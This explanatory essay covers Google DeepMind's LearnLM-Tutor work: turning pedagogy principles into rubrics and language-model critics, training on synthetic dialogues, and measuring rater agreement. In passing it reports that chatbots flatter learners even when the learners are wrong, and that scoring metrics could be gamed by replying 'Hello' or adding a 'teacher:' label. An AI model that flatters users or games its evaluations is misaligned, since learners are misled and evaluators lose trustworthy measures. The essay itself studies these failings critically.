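# Irina Jurenka on Turning Learning Science into Measurable AI Tutor Behaviors

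## Why good teaching was hard to specify for a chatbot (2023 to early 2024)

Irina Jurenka is the research lead for AI in education at Google DeepMind. Since about 2023, she and her colleagues have worked on language models that tutor students through conversation instead of just answering their questions. Most of the difficulty lies in pedagogy, the methods a teacher uses to help someone learn. A model can answer physics questions correctly and still teach physics badly. The team takes broad principles from learning science, the study of how people learn, and restates them as specific things a tutor does or fails to do in a conversation. It then trains and tests models on those behaviors. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) was the first long account of the work. It introduced LearnLM-Tutor, an experimental tutor that the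 team built by further training Gemini 1.0, then Google's general-purpose language model.

Jurenka came to AI tutoring from research rather than teaching. ASU+GSV Summit's *Irina Jurenka*, a conference biography, says she studied experimental psychology at Westminster University and then took a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford, on how the auditory brain processes speech. At DeepMind she worked on reasoning in language models before she moved to education. In Horn's *DeepMind's Learnings in Developing an AI Tutor*, a podcast interview, Diane Tavenner asked whether she thought of herself as a learning scientist. Jurenka said she did not, though "maybe I'm a beginner learning scientist," and pointed to the people she relies on, including learning scientists on the team, a teacher it had just hired, a second teacher who consults for it, and academic advisers. Markus Kunesch,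 the project's technical lead, has a doctorate in black hole physics, as BOLD's *GUEST PODCAST* notes. Most of the people who knew how to train the model were therefore not experts in teaching, and those who were had to make their knowledge explicit for them.

### What a helpful model does to a learner

Companies train general chatbots to be helpful, which in practice means resolving the user's request in a single reply. This is usually what people want, but a student who asks for the answer to a homework problem gets it and misses the practice the homework was meant to provide. Jurenka and colleagues add that expert-sounding answers on demand can give students an "illusion of mastery", a sense of having learned something they have only read.

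Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 adds 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it and gets 3x = 25. A human tutor might ask what happened to the 5. A chatbot with no special instructions tends to print the whole worked solution. The student then has the right answer, but nobody knows whether the error was a slip or a misunderstanding of how equations work.

Other groups' studies of chatbots as tutors had found many such failings, which Jurenka and colleagues collected. Human tutors usually lead a session and ask more questions than the learner does. Chatbots seldom asked follow-up questions, and when researchers instructed them to, the questions were often poor. Long conversations wandered, and the replies got worse. The models also tended to agree with or flatter users, even when the user was wrong. This sycophancy is a serious defect in a tutor because much of tutoring is noticing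 mistakes. Learners could also get a model to stop teaching them, sometimes without meaning to.

Chatbot replies were also often too long. Models put everything relevant into one reply, as if no other would follow, producing what teachers called a "wall of text". Such replies increase the learner's cognitive load, the demand that material places on limited working memory. They could also contain errors, worded as confidently as everything else, that a beginner would struggle to spot.

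Part of the problem comes from the models' initial training data rather than from training for helpfulness. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which contains very little good tutoring. People publish explanations and solutions, but rarely transcripts of a teacher patiently drawing an answer out of a confused student.

Jurenka and colleagues warned that models were improving fast enough to make some of these findings out of date by publication. But the team's next major paper, *LearnLM* (December 2024), still began with the same basic complaint that AI systems present information by default where a human tutor would engage the learner.

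### No agreed description of good teaching

To change the default, the team had to specify what should replace it. They looked to learning science but found less guidance than an engineer would hope for. The field is scattered across many disciplines, and studies within a single discipline often test different techniques with little overlap. Jurenka and colleagues cite a review by Koedinger and colleagues that drew thirty separate instructional principles from only nine sources. They also quote the education researcher Robert Slavin's verdict that his field was "finally entering the 20th century" at the start of the 21st century.

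The evidence behind any one principle is also narrow. Most studies use small, similar groups of people, usually in rich Western countries, and test one subject at one level of difficulty. If a technique helps American undergraduates with algebra, we can't tell from that study whether it would help a ten-year-old with reading.

Combining the principles makes good teaching much harder to specify. If each of the thirty principles were either on or off in a given lesson, there would be 2^30 possible lessons, or a little over a billion. Real techniques also vary by degree. A teacher who spaces out practice has to choose how many days to leave between sessions, and one who uses worked examples has to choose how many to show before asking a question. The best choices probably depend on the student and the subject too. Jurenka and colleagues picture all possible teaching as a complicated surface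 in a space of many dimensions, with small patches of excellent teaching that nobody has a reliable way to find.

There may be no single best reply, even for a particular student and subject. A tutor responding to 3x = 25 could ask the student to check the answer by substitution, point to the line with the error, or set a simpler equation first. A good teacher could defend any of these. This also made replies hard to score, because many automatic metrics for chatbots compare a reply with one reference answer and reward similarity. Jurenka and colleagues mention earlier findings that a tutor could do well on some such metrics by always responding with "Hello", and that starting a reply with the label "teacher:" could raise its score. Human judges are an improvement, but they disagree about which reply is better. It is also unclear whether learners or teachers should judge, or how to combine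 their views when they differ.

Good teaching could be hard to specify for two reasons. Researchers may not yet know what works, which more and better studies could in principle fix, or the right way to teach may depend so much on who is learning, what, and where that no amount of research would produce one answer for everybody. Jurenka leaned toward the second explanation in October 2024, when she discussed good teaching with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's *AI in the Classroom with Irina Jurenka* (2024). OneCerebral's newsletter *AI in EdTech*, which summarized the conversation, reports her view that no teaching strategy is universal and that what works for one student may fail with another. History was an example because it involves sensitive topics that need careful handling. She wanted teachers to be able to steer a tutor toward their own style and the cultural setting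 of the subject.

The argument has a limit, because people who cannot agree on what excellent teaching is may still readily agree on what bad teaching is. Hardly any teacher, for example, would defend giving a student the full solution at the first sign of trouble. A team could make much progress just by removing the faults that everyone recognizes.

### Why written instructions were not enough

The easiest way to change a chatbot's behavior is to prompt it, which means writing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the conversation starts. Most developers of AI tutors did this, and 25 of 33 papers at a 2023 workshop on generative AI for education relied on prompting. In a widely used tutoring prompt, Mollick and Mollick instruct the model to introduce itself as an AI tutor, ask only one question at a time, and begin by finding out what the student wants to learn.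 The team later used this prompt for its comparison model.

Instructions of that kind are easy to write, but a tutor needs many more that are harder to specify. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide when the tutor should stop asking questions and explain, how many failed attempts justify a hint, and whether that number changes if the student is upset or has an exam the next morning. The prompt has to list what to do and when, what to avoid and when, and all the exceptions. Jurenka and colleagues thought that, given the state of the science, nobody could write that list.

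Jurenka's team compared prompted chatbots with intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of educational software. Most of these are expert systems, the dominant approach to AI in the 1970s and 1980s, in which programmers encode specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, such as which hint to show when a student makes a particular error. Writing the rules took an estimated 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of teaching, and the finished program could not hold an open conversation or leave its planned path. Studies have found large effects on learning in some cases and almost none in others. A prompted language model is far more flexible and far quicker to build, but in the team's view it shares the older systems' basic limitation that it can teach only as well as somebody can describe good teaching.

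The comparison is useful but somewhat too strong. A rule in an expert system has to define its conditions exactly, whereas a prompt can tell the model to slow down "if the student seems frustrated" without defining frustration. This shifts some of the judgment from the rule writer to the model. Whether that helps depends on how well the model judges, and in 2023 a model that had learned to please its user was unlikely to be good at judging when to withhold an answer.

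The team's attempts at prompting had mixed results. Instructing the model to ask for the student's grade level and match its vocabulary to the student's age worked well. But the team concluded that most of pedagogy was "too nuanced to be explained with prompting", and the model followed the instructions inconsistently because its earlier training still biased it toward quick, complete answers. EdTechnical's *Inside the black box*, the notes to a podcast series on the project, gives the same two motives for the work, that helpfulness and sycophancy conflict with learning and that prompting can only partly correct them.

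Newer models follow instructions much more reliably, so the inconsistency was partly a limitation of 2023 models. But good teaching remains hard to write down even as models improve, because that difficulty does not come from the model.

Jurenka and colleagues turned to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behavior, and kept prompts for more superficial adjustments. They hoped a model could absorb from examples some of the intuition that teachers cannot put into rules. But somebody still has to write or choose the examples and decide which ones show good teaching, and the team acknowledged that education had neither enough high-quality data nor a good measure of success. By the end of 2024, the team had partly returned to written instructions by training the model to follow whatever description of teaching a teacher or developer supplied.

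### Asking learners and teachers

Since the team could not get a specification from the literature, it turned to the people who would use the tutor. It held two workshops in the UK, one with 60 learners, mainly university students, and one with 34 educators, mainly high school teachers of science and mathematics. Groups of five to eight described their own experience of education, then imagined a struggling learner and discussed how AI might help or make things worse. Learners talked about poor time management, overload, and material that seemed irrelevant to them. Many already used chatbots, worked around the faults, and felt more comfortable asking for clarification from an AI than from a human tutor, who might judge them. The educators were more skeptical. They worried about false information, cheating, and long replies not suited to the student's level, and warned that students could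 become dependent on AI.

In a smaller, more detailed study, three adults who wanted to learn to program in Python enrolled in an online course. During its first weeks, they chatted with what was presented as an AI tutor, but members of the research team were typing the replies. Designers call this a "Wizard of Oz" test, and it shows how people behave with a product before anyone has built it. The three learners wanted short messages, small steps, and frequent checks on what they knew. They also did not want the tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in working things out for themselves.

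In parallel, the researchers interviewed six teachers and academics who specialize in AI and learning, and used the interviews to derive rules for any tutor, human or machine. A tutor should not give away solutions prematurely, and should ask questions to find out what the learner does and does not understand. It should also recognize when a learner is struggling and check in without being asked. A separate list applied only to AI tutors, which should not repeat themselves word for word, claim to have a body, or claim to have taken actions in the real world.

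The last source was ShiffBot, a chatbot that a Google team built for Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube, and his students. The team first interviewed them and watched his classes. ShiffBot ran inside the code editor that Shiffman already used for teaching. When a student asked for help, the software searched his video lectures for relevant passages, so that the bot could send the student to a lecture instead of simply answering. One student liked that it "doesn't just give the answer." The bot also imitated Shiffman's encouraging manner. LearnLM-Tutor adopted ShiffBot's guiding principles, including that a tutor should help learners discover their own answers and be a safe place to make mistakes, but not Shiffman's personality or teaching style. Leaving those out was sensible for a general product, though they were the part of the project most particular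 to one good teacher.

This is limited evidence for a general theory of tutoring, and in one respect it repeats the weakness the team had found in learning science. The workshop participants were British and mostly university students or science teachers, and Jurenka and colleagues say they need to reach broader groups. The three Python learners had chosen to study out of interest, and a teenager who mainly wants to finish homework would probably have asked for a different tutor. Still, the Python learners, the interviewed educators, and the ShiffBot participants independently warned against giving answers away, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

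This rule is also harder for a chatbot to follow than for a person. A human tutor can answer a question with another question because politeness keeps the student from leaving, and the tutor can see from the student's face when they are losing patience. With a chatbot, as Jurenka and colleagues point out, learners feel free to demand the answer or close the window. The interviews also did not define "prematurely", the word the rule depends on, so two experienced teachers could both accept the rule and still give the student with 3x = 25 a first hint at quite different times.

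## How five principles became questions about a tutor's replies (the 2024 rubrics)

A teacher can follow the advice not to give away solutions prematurely, but scoring a tutor on it requires deciding what a rater should look for. Jurenka and colleagues chose five broad principles to prioritize, based on the workshops, the interviews and a review of the research literature. With advice from teachers, they rewrote each principle as behaviors that a person or a program could look for in a tutor's messages. The resulting rubrics are fixed lists of statements or questions that raters use to judge a tutor. One has nine items for single messages, and another has 27 statements for whole conversations. The team also wrote questions for critics, which are language models that each judge whether a reply shows one behavior.

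| Principle | Explanation given | Single-message items | Whole-conversation statements | Critic tasks (number of test messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage active learning | Learners should work with information through discussion, practice and creation instead of passively absorbing it | Promotes engagement; guides the student to an answer | 4, including asking questions and not giving answers away too quickly | Do not reveal the answer (32); guide towards the answer (17); promote active engagement (26) |
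| Manage cognitive load | Tutors should use several modalities, structure information well and split it into manageable chunks | Explains concepts clearly | 8, including manageable chunks, sensible order and no irrelevant information | Stay on topic (99) |
| Deepen metacognition | Thinking about their own thinking lets learners carry skills beyond a single context | Identifies mistakes; identifies successes | 3: helping students find their own mistakes, constructive feedback, stating the aims of the session | Identify and address misconceptions (20) |
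| Stimulate curiosity | Motivation leads to lifelong learning and to self-efficacy, a belief in one's own ability | Inspires interest; monitors motivation; speaks encouragingly | 3, including adapting to a frustrated student | Communicate with positive tone (20); respond to feelings the learner states (13) |
| Adapt to the learner | Tutors should assess the learner's current state and goals, and plan how to bridge the gap | Identifies the student's goal or prior knowledge | 5, including the right level of explanation and helping a stuck student | Adapt to the learner's level (18) |

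The rubrics don't cover every part of the principles. LearnLM-Tutor handled only text, so raters couldn't check whether it presented information in several modalities. Lifelong learning, one of the reasons for stimulating curiosity, takes decades to observe, so raters could only check whether the tutor did things that are supposed to lead to it. More generally, the principles are about what happens in the learner, such as practicing or reflecting. The rubric items cover only what the tutor writes, so the rubrics rely on the assumption that the right messages will get the learner to practice and reflect.

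### Choosing the conversations and the judges

The team also had to decide who would talk to the tutor. Real students would give the most valid conversations, but they are hard to recruit, and Jurenka and colleagues thought it ethically hard to justify testing a possibly poor tutor on them. Paid participants who play students are easy to find and can consent to the test. Novices among them may learn something, but they are less likely to doubt what the tutor tells them. Experts can judge the replies and discuss advanced topics, though they may never ask a beginner's naive questions.

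Participants who talk freely can follow their own interests, but some will have short, low-effort conversations, and the group may never reach the situations the team most wants to see. A script solves both problems, but it makes people pursue goals they do not have.

The team faced a similar choice between learners and teachers as judges. Learners use the tutor directly and are easier to recruit, but they can't always tell whether its teaching is good or its facts are right. Teachers are better judges of teaching, and they decide whether to recommend a tutor to students. The team gave the pedagogy rubrics to people with teaching expertise and asked learners for their impressions in a separate seven-question survey.

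Every option had a drawback, so the team varied these choices across the seven benchmarks it built. It acknowledged that it had not systematically studied how each choice affects the validity of the result.

### Rating single messages

For the single-message ratings, participants spent 45 minutes with a tutor discussing an educational video they had picked from a list. Teaching experts then read the transcripts in software that showed one message at a time, so they judged each tutor message knowing only what had come before it.

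For each of the nine items, the rater judged whether the tutor should show the behavior at this point in the conversation and whether it did. The instructions described every item in detail, with good and bad examples. The team analyzed only messages with at least three independent ratings and took the majority answer.

Because of the first question, a tutor doesn't lose marks for failing to point out a mistake when the student has made none. The question also deals with some of the dependence on context that had made good teaching so hard to specify, because the list fixes which behaviors count but the rater decides whether each one belongs at this moment. In the earlier example, the student turned 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25. Almost any teacher would say the next message should deal with the mistake. It is much less clear whether the message should also try to inspire curiosity about algebra,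 and here the rubric depends entirely on the rater's own idea of good teaching.

### Rating whole conversations

Some faults do not show in a single message. A tutor can contradict what it wrote ten minutes earlier, or keep explaining at the same level long after the student has fallen behind. To catch these faults, the team used conversation-level ratings, in which the rater reads the whole transcript before judging.

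People with graduate-level knowledge of a subject held the conversations, playing learners in prepared scenarios. Each scenario specified a personality, a goal such as understanding how sound can be a wave, an opening message, and actions to take, such as asking for a quiz. Each participant played the same scenario with two different tutors. Teaching experts rated each conversation on the 27 statements, using a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". The experts could mark a statement as not applicable if they gave a reason. They then compared the two conversations on five broader questions, including which tutor was more like an excellent human tutor.

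Of the 27 statements, 23 belong to the five principles. The other four cover inaccuracies, expressing uncertainty, refusing reasonable questions, and overall quality. Cognitive load has eight statements and metacognition only three, probably because cognitive load is easier to describe as a property of text. A rater can see repetition or a confusing order on the page, but has to guess whether a student is reflecting on their own thinking.

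Six of the statements contain the word "appropriate". For example, the tutor should ask questions "where appropriate" and use analogies "as appropriate". This wording leaves an experienced teacher who has read the conversation to decide what is appropriate, though an engineer might find it frustratingly vague.

### How a critic works

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a team that changes its model every few days cannot wait for them, so the team used critics as a faster measure. For each task, the team and its teaching experts prepared learner messages designed to call for one behavior, sometimes with a lesson transcript or the start of a conversation. The tutor replied, and the critic judged the reply in context against written criteria. In most of the published prompts, the critic has to answer "Yes" or "No".

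The team used 99 learner messages to test staying on topic, including a question about the most popular channel on YouTube, and 17 to test guiding towards the answer, including a request for help finding the roots of x² + 2x = 0. Because the same tutor can answer the same message differently, the team collected three replies to each message and had the critic judge them separately. A score for guiding towards the answer is still based on only 51 replies to 17 messages.

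The critics were prompted models, and the one used for these tests was PaLM 2.0, an older Google model. Jurenka and colleagues had concluded that prompting could not make a model teach well, but they found that it worked better for judging, and gave several reasons. Judging a reply may be easier than writing one. A tutor has to balance everything at once, whereas each critic checks one behavior, on messages chosen to bring it out. The critic can also have information that the tutor lacks, such as the correct solution or the exact mistake in the student's work. And a critic can be a larger and slower model than would be practical in a live product, because no student is waiting for its answer.

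The misconceptions prompt shows how much this preparation helps. The critic is told that every student statement contains a mistake, so it doesn't have to work out whether the student is wrong, only whether the tutor objected. A tutor that objected to everything could do well on this test, so the team also checked whether the tutor recognized correct solutions in a separate set of tests on homework feedback.

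Jurenka and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the critics. Qualities such as empathy are hard to define in a prompt, and an ambiguous prompt leads to inconsistent judgments. The team also tuned each critic's prompt on a limited set of replies, so the critic could miss subtler faults in new ones.

### Active learning in all three rubrics

The 2024 rubrics turn active learning into questions more thoroughly than they do the other four principles. Suppose the tutor replies to the student who got 3x = 25 by asking, "What did you do with the 5?" A rater judging that message on its own would probably decide that the student should be participating at this point and that the question gets the student to participate. The rater would also judge whether the message guides the student towards the answer in appropriate steps.

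A rater judging the whole conversation would give that one question less weight. The four statements cover whether the tutor made the student think, gave the student openings to engage, promoted active engagement overall, and avoided giving answers away too quickly. A tutor that asked one good question and then lectured for the rest of the session would score poorly on most of them.

The critics use three tests for the principle. The first checks whether the tutor gave away the full answer. The second, for guiding towards the answer, uses two prompts. One checks whether the reply reveals the solution in any form, and the other checks whether it contains a hint or step the student can use, so a tutor cannot pass merely by withholding the answer. The third test checks for active engagement, such as asking the student to try something or offering a practice problem. The examples in its prompt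 are stricter than this suggests. When a student asks how to calculate the acceleration of a pushed object, a tutor that states the formula F = ma and adds "Does that make sense?" fails. The team evidently did not want a token question at the end of an explanation to count.

These items cover much of the principle, but none is specifically about creation, which the principle names alongside discussion and practice. None of the three critic tests includes what the student does next, so a tutor can pass by asking an excellent question even if the student replies "no idea" and has not learned very actively.

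### When two items conflict

In one example from the active-engagement prompt, a student suggests that 91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13. The tutor confirms that this is exactly right and asks whether 101 is prime. The prompt lists this reply as a pass, and most teachers would probably agree. The tutor credits the student's sound reasoning and gives them a new problem to try it on.

The prompt for not revealing the answer has a rule that "even confirming that the student is correct counts as giving away the answer," so the same reply fails. This is an inference from the two prompts, and Jurenka and colleagues did not report it. Each critic judged replies to its own set of learner messages, so the tutor never had to satisfy both prompts with one reply.

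The strict rule may well have had a practical purpose, because a student who wants the answer without the work can keep guessing until the tutor confirms one. But the rule makes no exception for a student who gives a reason along with an answer, as the student with 91 did.

The rule also covers partly correct answers, where the conflict is harder to excuse. Two of the team's message sets use the same puzzle, which asks for the smallest even number that can be made from the digits 1, 7, 1 and 6. In the misconceptions set, the student puts the smallest digits first and arrives at 1167, which is odd. A tutor might reply that starting with the smallest digits is a good idea but that 1167 is not even. This reply points out the mistake, as the misconceptions prompt requires. But under the answer-revealing prompt, telling students that they are partly right and explaining what is wrong also counts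 as giving the answer away, even though the conversation-level rubric rewards a tutor for acknowledging that part of a response is correct.

The human rubrics also contain two items that Jurenka and colleagues describe as naturally opposed: the tutor does not give away answers too quickly, and it does not ask too many questions, "unproductively withholding information". But a tutor can satisfy both, because "too quickly" and "too many" leave room for a sensible middle that the rater can recognize. Under the answer-revealing prompt, the tutor must never give away the answer in full, so whoever wrote the prompt had already made a decision that the human rubric leaves to a teacher reading the conversation.

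### What the critics leave out

The loss is greatest for cognitive load, for which the team lists a single critic task, staying on topic. This is relevant because digressions take up some of a learner's limited attention. But a tutor could answer every question with long, dense text and still pass, as long as the text was about the lesson. None of the listed pedagogy critics checks the length of a reply or the order of its ideas, although the conversation-level rubric has several statements about presentation.

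The metacognition principle becomes a question about how a tutor handles misconceptions. The LearnLM team's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), a later comparison of AI models as tutors, calls identifying mistakes a common way for tutors to deepen metacognition, and students can hardly reflect on an error they don't know about. But a tutor that finds the error for the student does part of the student's metacognitive work. The conversation-level rubric rewards a tutor that guides students to discover their own mistakes, but the misconceptions prompt tells the critic to fail a tutor that "does not point out the mistake directly".

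A tutor could suggest that the student with 3x = 25 solve for x and put the result back into the original equation. This is a good way to let the student discover the error, but the reply would fail under the wording of the misconceptions prompt. The prompt's examples are somewhat more lenient. In one, a student calculates an acceleration correctly but gives the wrong units, and the tutor asks the student to look at the units again. The reply passes even though the student still has to work out what is wrong. A tutor could satisfy both rubrics by showing where the error is without correcting it, but the more it leaves for the student to find, the more likely the critic is to fail it.

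For curiosity, the critics measure tone and responses to stated feelings. If a student asks for a quiz, a tutor that replies "Ok. What is 1 + 1?" fails the tone test, while one that first says it would be happy to help and then asks the same question passes. This is a fair test of friendliness, but a friendly tutor can still be dull, and only the human rubrics assess whether the tutor stimulated the student's interest.

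The critic for adapting to the learner's level has the opposite problem, because its prompt combines five requirements that the tutor must all meet. Two of them, not giving answers to quiz questions and checking the student's understanding, overlap with active learning. In one example, a student does not know what angular velocity is. A tutor that defines it correctly in two sentences fails. The reply that passes is about 85 words, compares angular velocity to a spinning record, and ends by asking whether the student knows what radians are. It is probably better for a confused beginner, but the single score does not show whether the short answer failed because of its level, its missing question, or both.

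Jurenka and colleagues deliberately measured the same principle in several ways, partly to see whether the measures would agree, and partly because a question for a teacher needs different wording from one for a language model. They did not intend staying on topic to represent all of cognitive load. One of the seven benchmarks did not use a list of behaviors. For this benchmark, the team collected 100 chats between human tutors and learners, and calculated the probability each model assigned to the tutors' messages compared with ordinary conversation. A model that had learned to teach should assign them a higher probability. This method avoids having to define good teaching, but it takes whatever those tutors did as the standard, and the team had found the tutors' skill uneven.

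Using several measures is a good way to avoid gaps, since one rubric can cover what another misses, but it helps less when rubrics contradict each other. If a tutor scores well with the misconceptions critic but badly on helping students find their own mistakes, the team cannot tell from the scores whether the tutor has a weakness or the two items reward different teaching. The critics also had more influence than such narrow measures should have, because the team relied mainly on their scores while developing the model and collected human ratings at the end of each training phase.

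The team called the rubric its first attempt and planned to revise it. By December 2024, *LearnLM* had a revised rubric, kept the scenarios and conversation-level ratings, and stated that the right behavior in one context might contradict the right behavior in another. The team kept the five principles, which are the rubric categories in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar*, a short statement on how the company designs its learning products, also lists them as the standard for measuring the model.

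## What the 2024 tests found, and the trade-offs they exposed

The first results from these rubrics are for Gemini 1.0, which Google has since replaced several times, so they are a poor guide to how well current models teach. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found in *StudentBench* that an hour with general-purpose models running on two short prompts raised scores on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, about as much as an hour with a human tutor. The 2024 tests are still useful for seeing which teaching behaviors the team managed to train and measure, and what it may have lost in exchange.

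### Training on written conversations

The team built five successive versions of its tutor, and LearnLM-Tutor is the fifth. It fine-tuned all of them on example conversations.

The team first took examples from the chats between human tutors and learners that it also used as a benchmark. The tutoring in these transcripts was uneven, and tutors and learners also discussed their pay and the study's software. Both could send messages at any time, so a learner's question might appear in the middle of an explanation and look out of order.

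Even a good human tutor is an imperfect example for a machine, because the tutor can truthfully talk about personal experiences that a machine doesn't have. The first version, which learned only from these transcripts, replied as if it were human 62% of the time to questions such as what it had done on the long weekend. The rate fell to 2% in the second version, when the team added synthetic dialogues to the training data.

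From the third version on, the team dropped the transcripts and relied on conversations created for the purpose. In some, one language model played the tutor and another the learner. When the learner model was about to make a mistake, the software alerted the tutor model, which could then correct it. Researchers filtered and edited these conversations. The team also turned math word problems into dialogues, using step-by-step solutions written by people so that the math was more likely to be right. Finally, the team worked with teachers, and with some drafting help from AI, to write a small set of "golden conversations" that showed all the behaviors it wanted.

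Jurenka and colleagues found that the model learned style from the more human examples, such as when to pause and how to encourage, and substance from the more synthetic ones, such as how to find and correct a mistake. Teaching experts gave single messages average scores of 0.57 and 0.59 out of 1 for the two versions that used the transcripts, and 0.89 for the third. The team dropped the transcripts and added the math dialogues and some golden conversations at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to this large jump.

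Teachers wrote the golden conversations to show the behaviors the team wanted, and raters then scored the tutor on much the same behaviors. A high score is good evidence that the tutor learned those behaviors, but only indirect evidence that students would learn more from it.

### The comparison with a prompted Gemini 1.0

The team compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0 running Mollick and Mollick's tutoring prompt. Learners rated LearnLM-Tutor higher on most of the seven survey questions, with 27 responses for LearnLM-Tutor and 33 for Gemini 1.0. Only one difference was statistically significant after a correction for asking several questions. Learners felt more confident after using LearnLM-Tutor that they could apply what they had learned on their own. That is encouraging, but a survey cannot show whether their confidence was justified, and the team had warned that chatbots can give students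 an illusion of mastery.

Teaching experts who rated single messages also found one significant difference, in promoting engagement. Those who rated whole conversations scored LearnLM-Tutor higher on average on every teaching statement except the one about not contradicting itself. Two of these differences were significant, one for making the student think by asking questions and the other for giving the student openings to engage. All three of the experts' significant results concern active learning, the principle the team had translated most fully into observable behavior.

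The experts' overall preferences were clearer. They compared 189 pairs of conversations and significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five criteria: teaching better, resembling an excellent human tutor, understanding the student, and helping the student. They had no preference on accuracy. In a separate check, raters fully verified the facts in 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's factual messages and 96% of Gemini 1.0's, a difference that was not significant.

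It is a little odd that experts clearly preferred one tutor when the two differed on so few of the individual statements. Many small improvements may have added up, and direct comparison may be more sensitive than rating each conversation on a scale. The experts may also have responded to something about good tutoring that is not on the list, which would matter more for the attempt to turn teaching into a checklist. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

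The tutors ran on different prompts because the team had designed its prompt to work with its training data and thought it unsuitable for an unmodified Gemini. The results therefore compare two combinations of model and prompt, so the effect of fine-tuning alone is unknown.

The team also switched the underlying model from PaLM 2.0, which the first four versions used, to Gemini 1.0 for the fifth, so the final improvement comes partly from Google's general progress. The fourth version had far outperformed PaLM 2.0 on many measures, but LearnLM-Tutor's lead over a prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller. A better general model had evidently closed much of the gap without special training in teaching.

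### Where raters agreed

The reliability of these scores depends on how closely the raters agreed about what they saw. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.66 means that raters disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance, while 0.02 means that they disagreed almost as much.

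| Behavior rated in single messages | Principle | Alpha, LearnLM-Tutor | Alpha, Gemini 1.0 | Messages analyzed (LearnLM-Tutor / Gemini 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes engagement | Active learning | 0.66 | 0.55 | 331 / 259 |
| Explains concepts | Cognitive load | 0.66 | 0.66 | 274 / 369 |
| Identifies successes | Metacognition | 0.43 | 0.47 | 104 / 76 |
| Guides the student | Active learning | 0.32 | 0.32 | 175 / 191 |
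| Speaks encouragingly | Curiosity | 0.30 | 0.24 | 229 / 203 |
| Identifies mistakes | Metacognition | 0.28 | 0.23 | 24 / 16 |
| Inspires interest | Curiosity | 0.07 | -0.01 | 201 / 216 |
| Identifies the student's goal | Adapting to the learner | 0.03 | -0.01 | 218 / 231 |
| Monitors motivation | Curiosity | 0.02 | -0.04 | 159 / 157 |

Raters agreed reasonably well on whether a tutor explained a concept clearly and kept the student participating, and somewhat on the metacognition items. Motivation isn't visible in a transcript, and raters showed almost no agreement on two of the three curiosity items. They also showed almost none on the only item for adapting to the learner. The majority verdict of three raters therefore means very little on those three items.

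The disagreement may also come from the rubric's first question, whether the tutor should show the behavior at this point. The team reported one alpha per item, so we can't tell whether raters disagreed about what the tutor should have done or about what it did.

Low alphas can exaggerate disagreement when nearly every answer is the same. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated AI comments on English learners' essays. They marked some faults at most twice per batch, and alpha fell sharply when they did not mark the same instances. LearnLM-Tutor's average score for single messages was 0.94, so nearly uniform answers may explain some of the low alphas here.

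Jurenka and colleagues defended their overall alpha of 0.36 as similar to values from comparable experiments. In an earlier study by Glaese and colleagues, raters who judged whether a chatbot had broken a general rule against harm reached 0.37. This is a fair defense of the average, but three of the nine items in Jurenka's study fall below the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.7 that her team cited as typical for individual rules in the earlier study.

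Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found low agreement among raters in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*. They recruited 35 people who reported teaching experience to compare human and AI tutors, without telling them that any tutor was an AI. Five people judged each of 210 pairs of short math conversations. Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.25 for empathy, 0.22 for engagement, 0.17 for scaffolding (helping students reach the answer themselves) and 0.11 for conciseness. One person's judgments on different qualities were more alike than different people's judgments on the same quality, which suggests that raters partly scored a general impression.

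Jurenka's raters agreed fairly well on engagement, which her team defined as whether the tutor kept the student participating, for example through questions or practice problems. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues used a different task and defined engagement as how involved or interested students appear to be. The narrower definition probably helped Jurenka's raters agree, but it left out whether the student was interested.

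Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement between raters and should give more weight to whether a label predicts better learning. Teachers may also disagree because several actions would be good. In *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025), all ten experts gave the same rating to a system's reasoning about a student's error in 74.7% of cases, but to its teaching action in only 26.7%. The low alphas for curiosity and adaptation therefore show only that this way of asking about these principles did not yield a dependable measurement, and the principles themselves may still be meaningful.

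### How closely critics matched people

The team relied mainly on critics while developing the tutor, so it mattered whether the critics agreed with people. Jurenka and colleagues report a "surprisingly strong correlation" between critics' and humans' average scores for single messages across versions of the tutor. But there were only a handful of versions, and the tutor generally improved over time. Two measures that rise together will correlate even if critics and teachers often disagree about particular replies.

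Later studies tested agreement case by case, with mixed results. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), language models judged math tutoring dialogues on set criteria, such as whether the tutor revealed the answer. They matched the human majority closely, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.74 to 0.91, although the human raters reached only 0.51 to 0.55 with one another. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of diagnosing why a student had gone wrong. The models' agreement with the human consensus was 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the two human raters' initial agreement of 0.59. But the models agreed more with one another, at 0.76 to 0.78, so they shared errors. A second critic's approval would therefore have been weak confirmation of the first's.

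This suggests that critics are most useful for the behaviors that are easiest to see in the text, which human raters also find easiest to judge. A team that relies on critics to guide its work will tend to improve those behaviors first.

### When to stop withholding the answer

Earlier versions of the tutor were too strict about not giving answers away. The team received feedback that these versions asked unnecessary questions, which slowed down and frustrated learners. For example, the student with 3x = 25 may welcome one question about the 5 but would probably not want several more.

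The team therefore trained later versions to withhold answers less. Between the third version and the fifth, conversation-level ratings fell for not giving answers away too quickly and rose for not asking too many questions. Jurenka and colleagues call the rise significant in one place but elsewhere say the gains between these versions fell short of statistical significance. Both ratings moved in the direction the team intended, but the rubric could only measure the trade-off, so the team had to decide that it was worth making.

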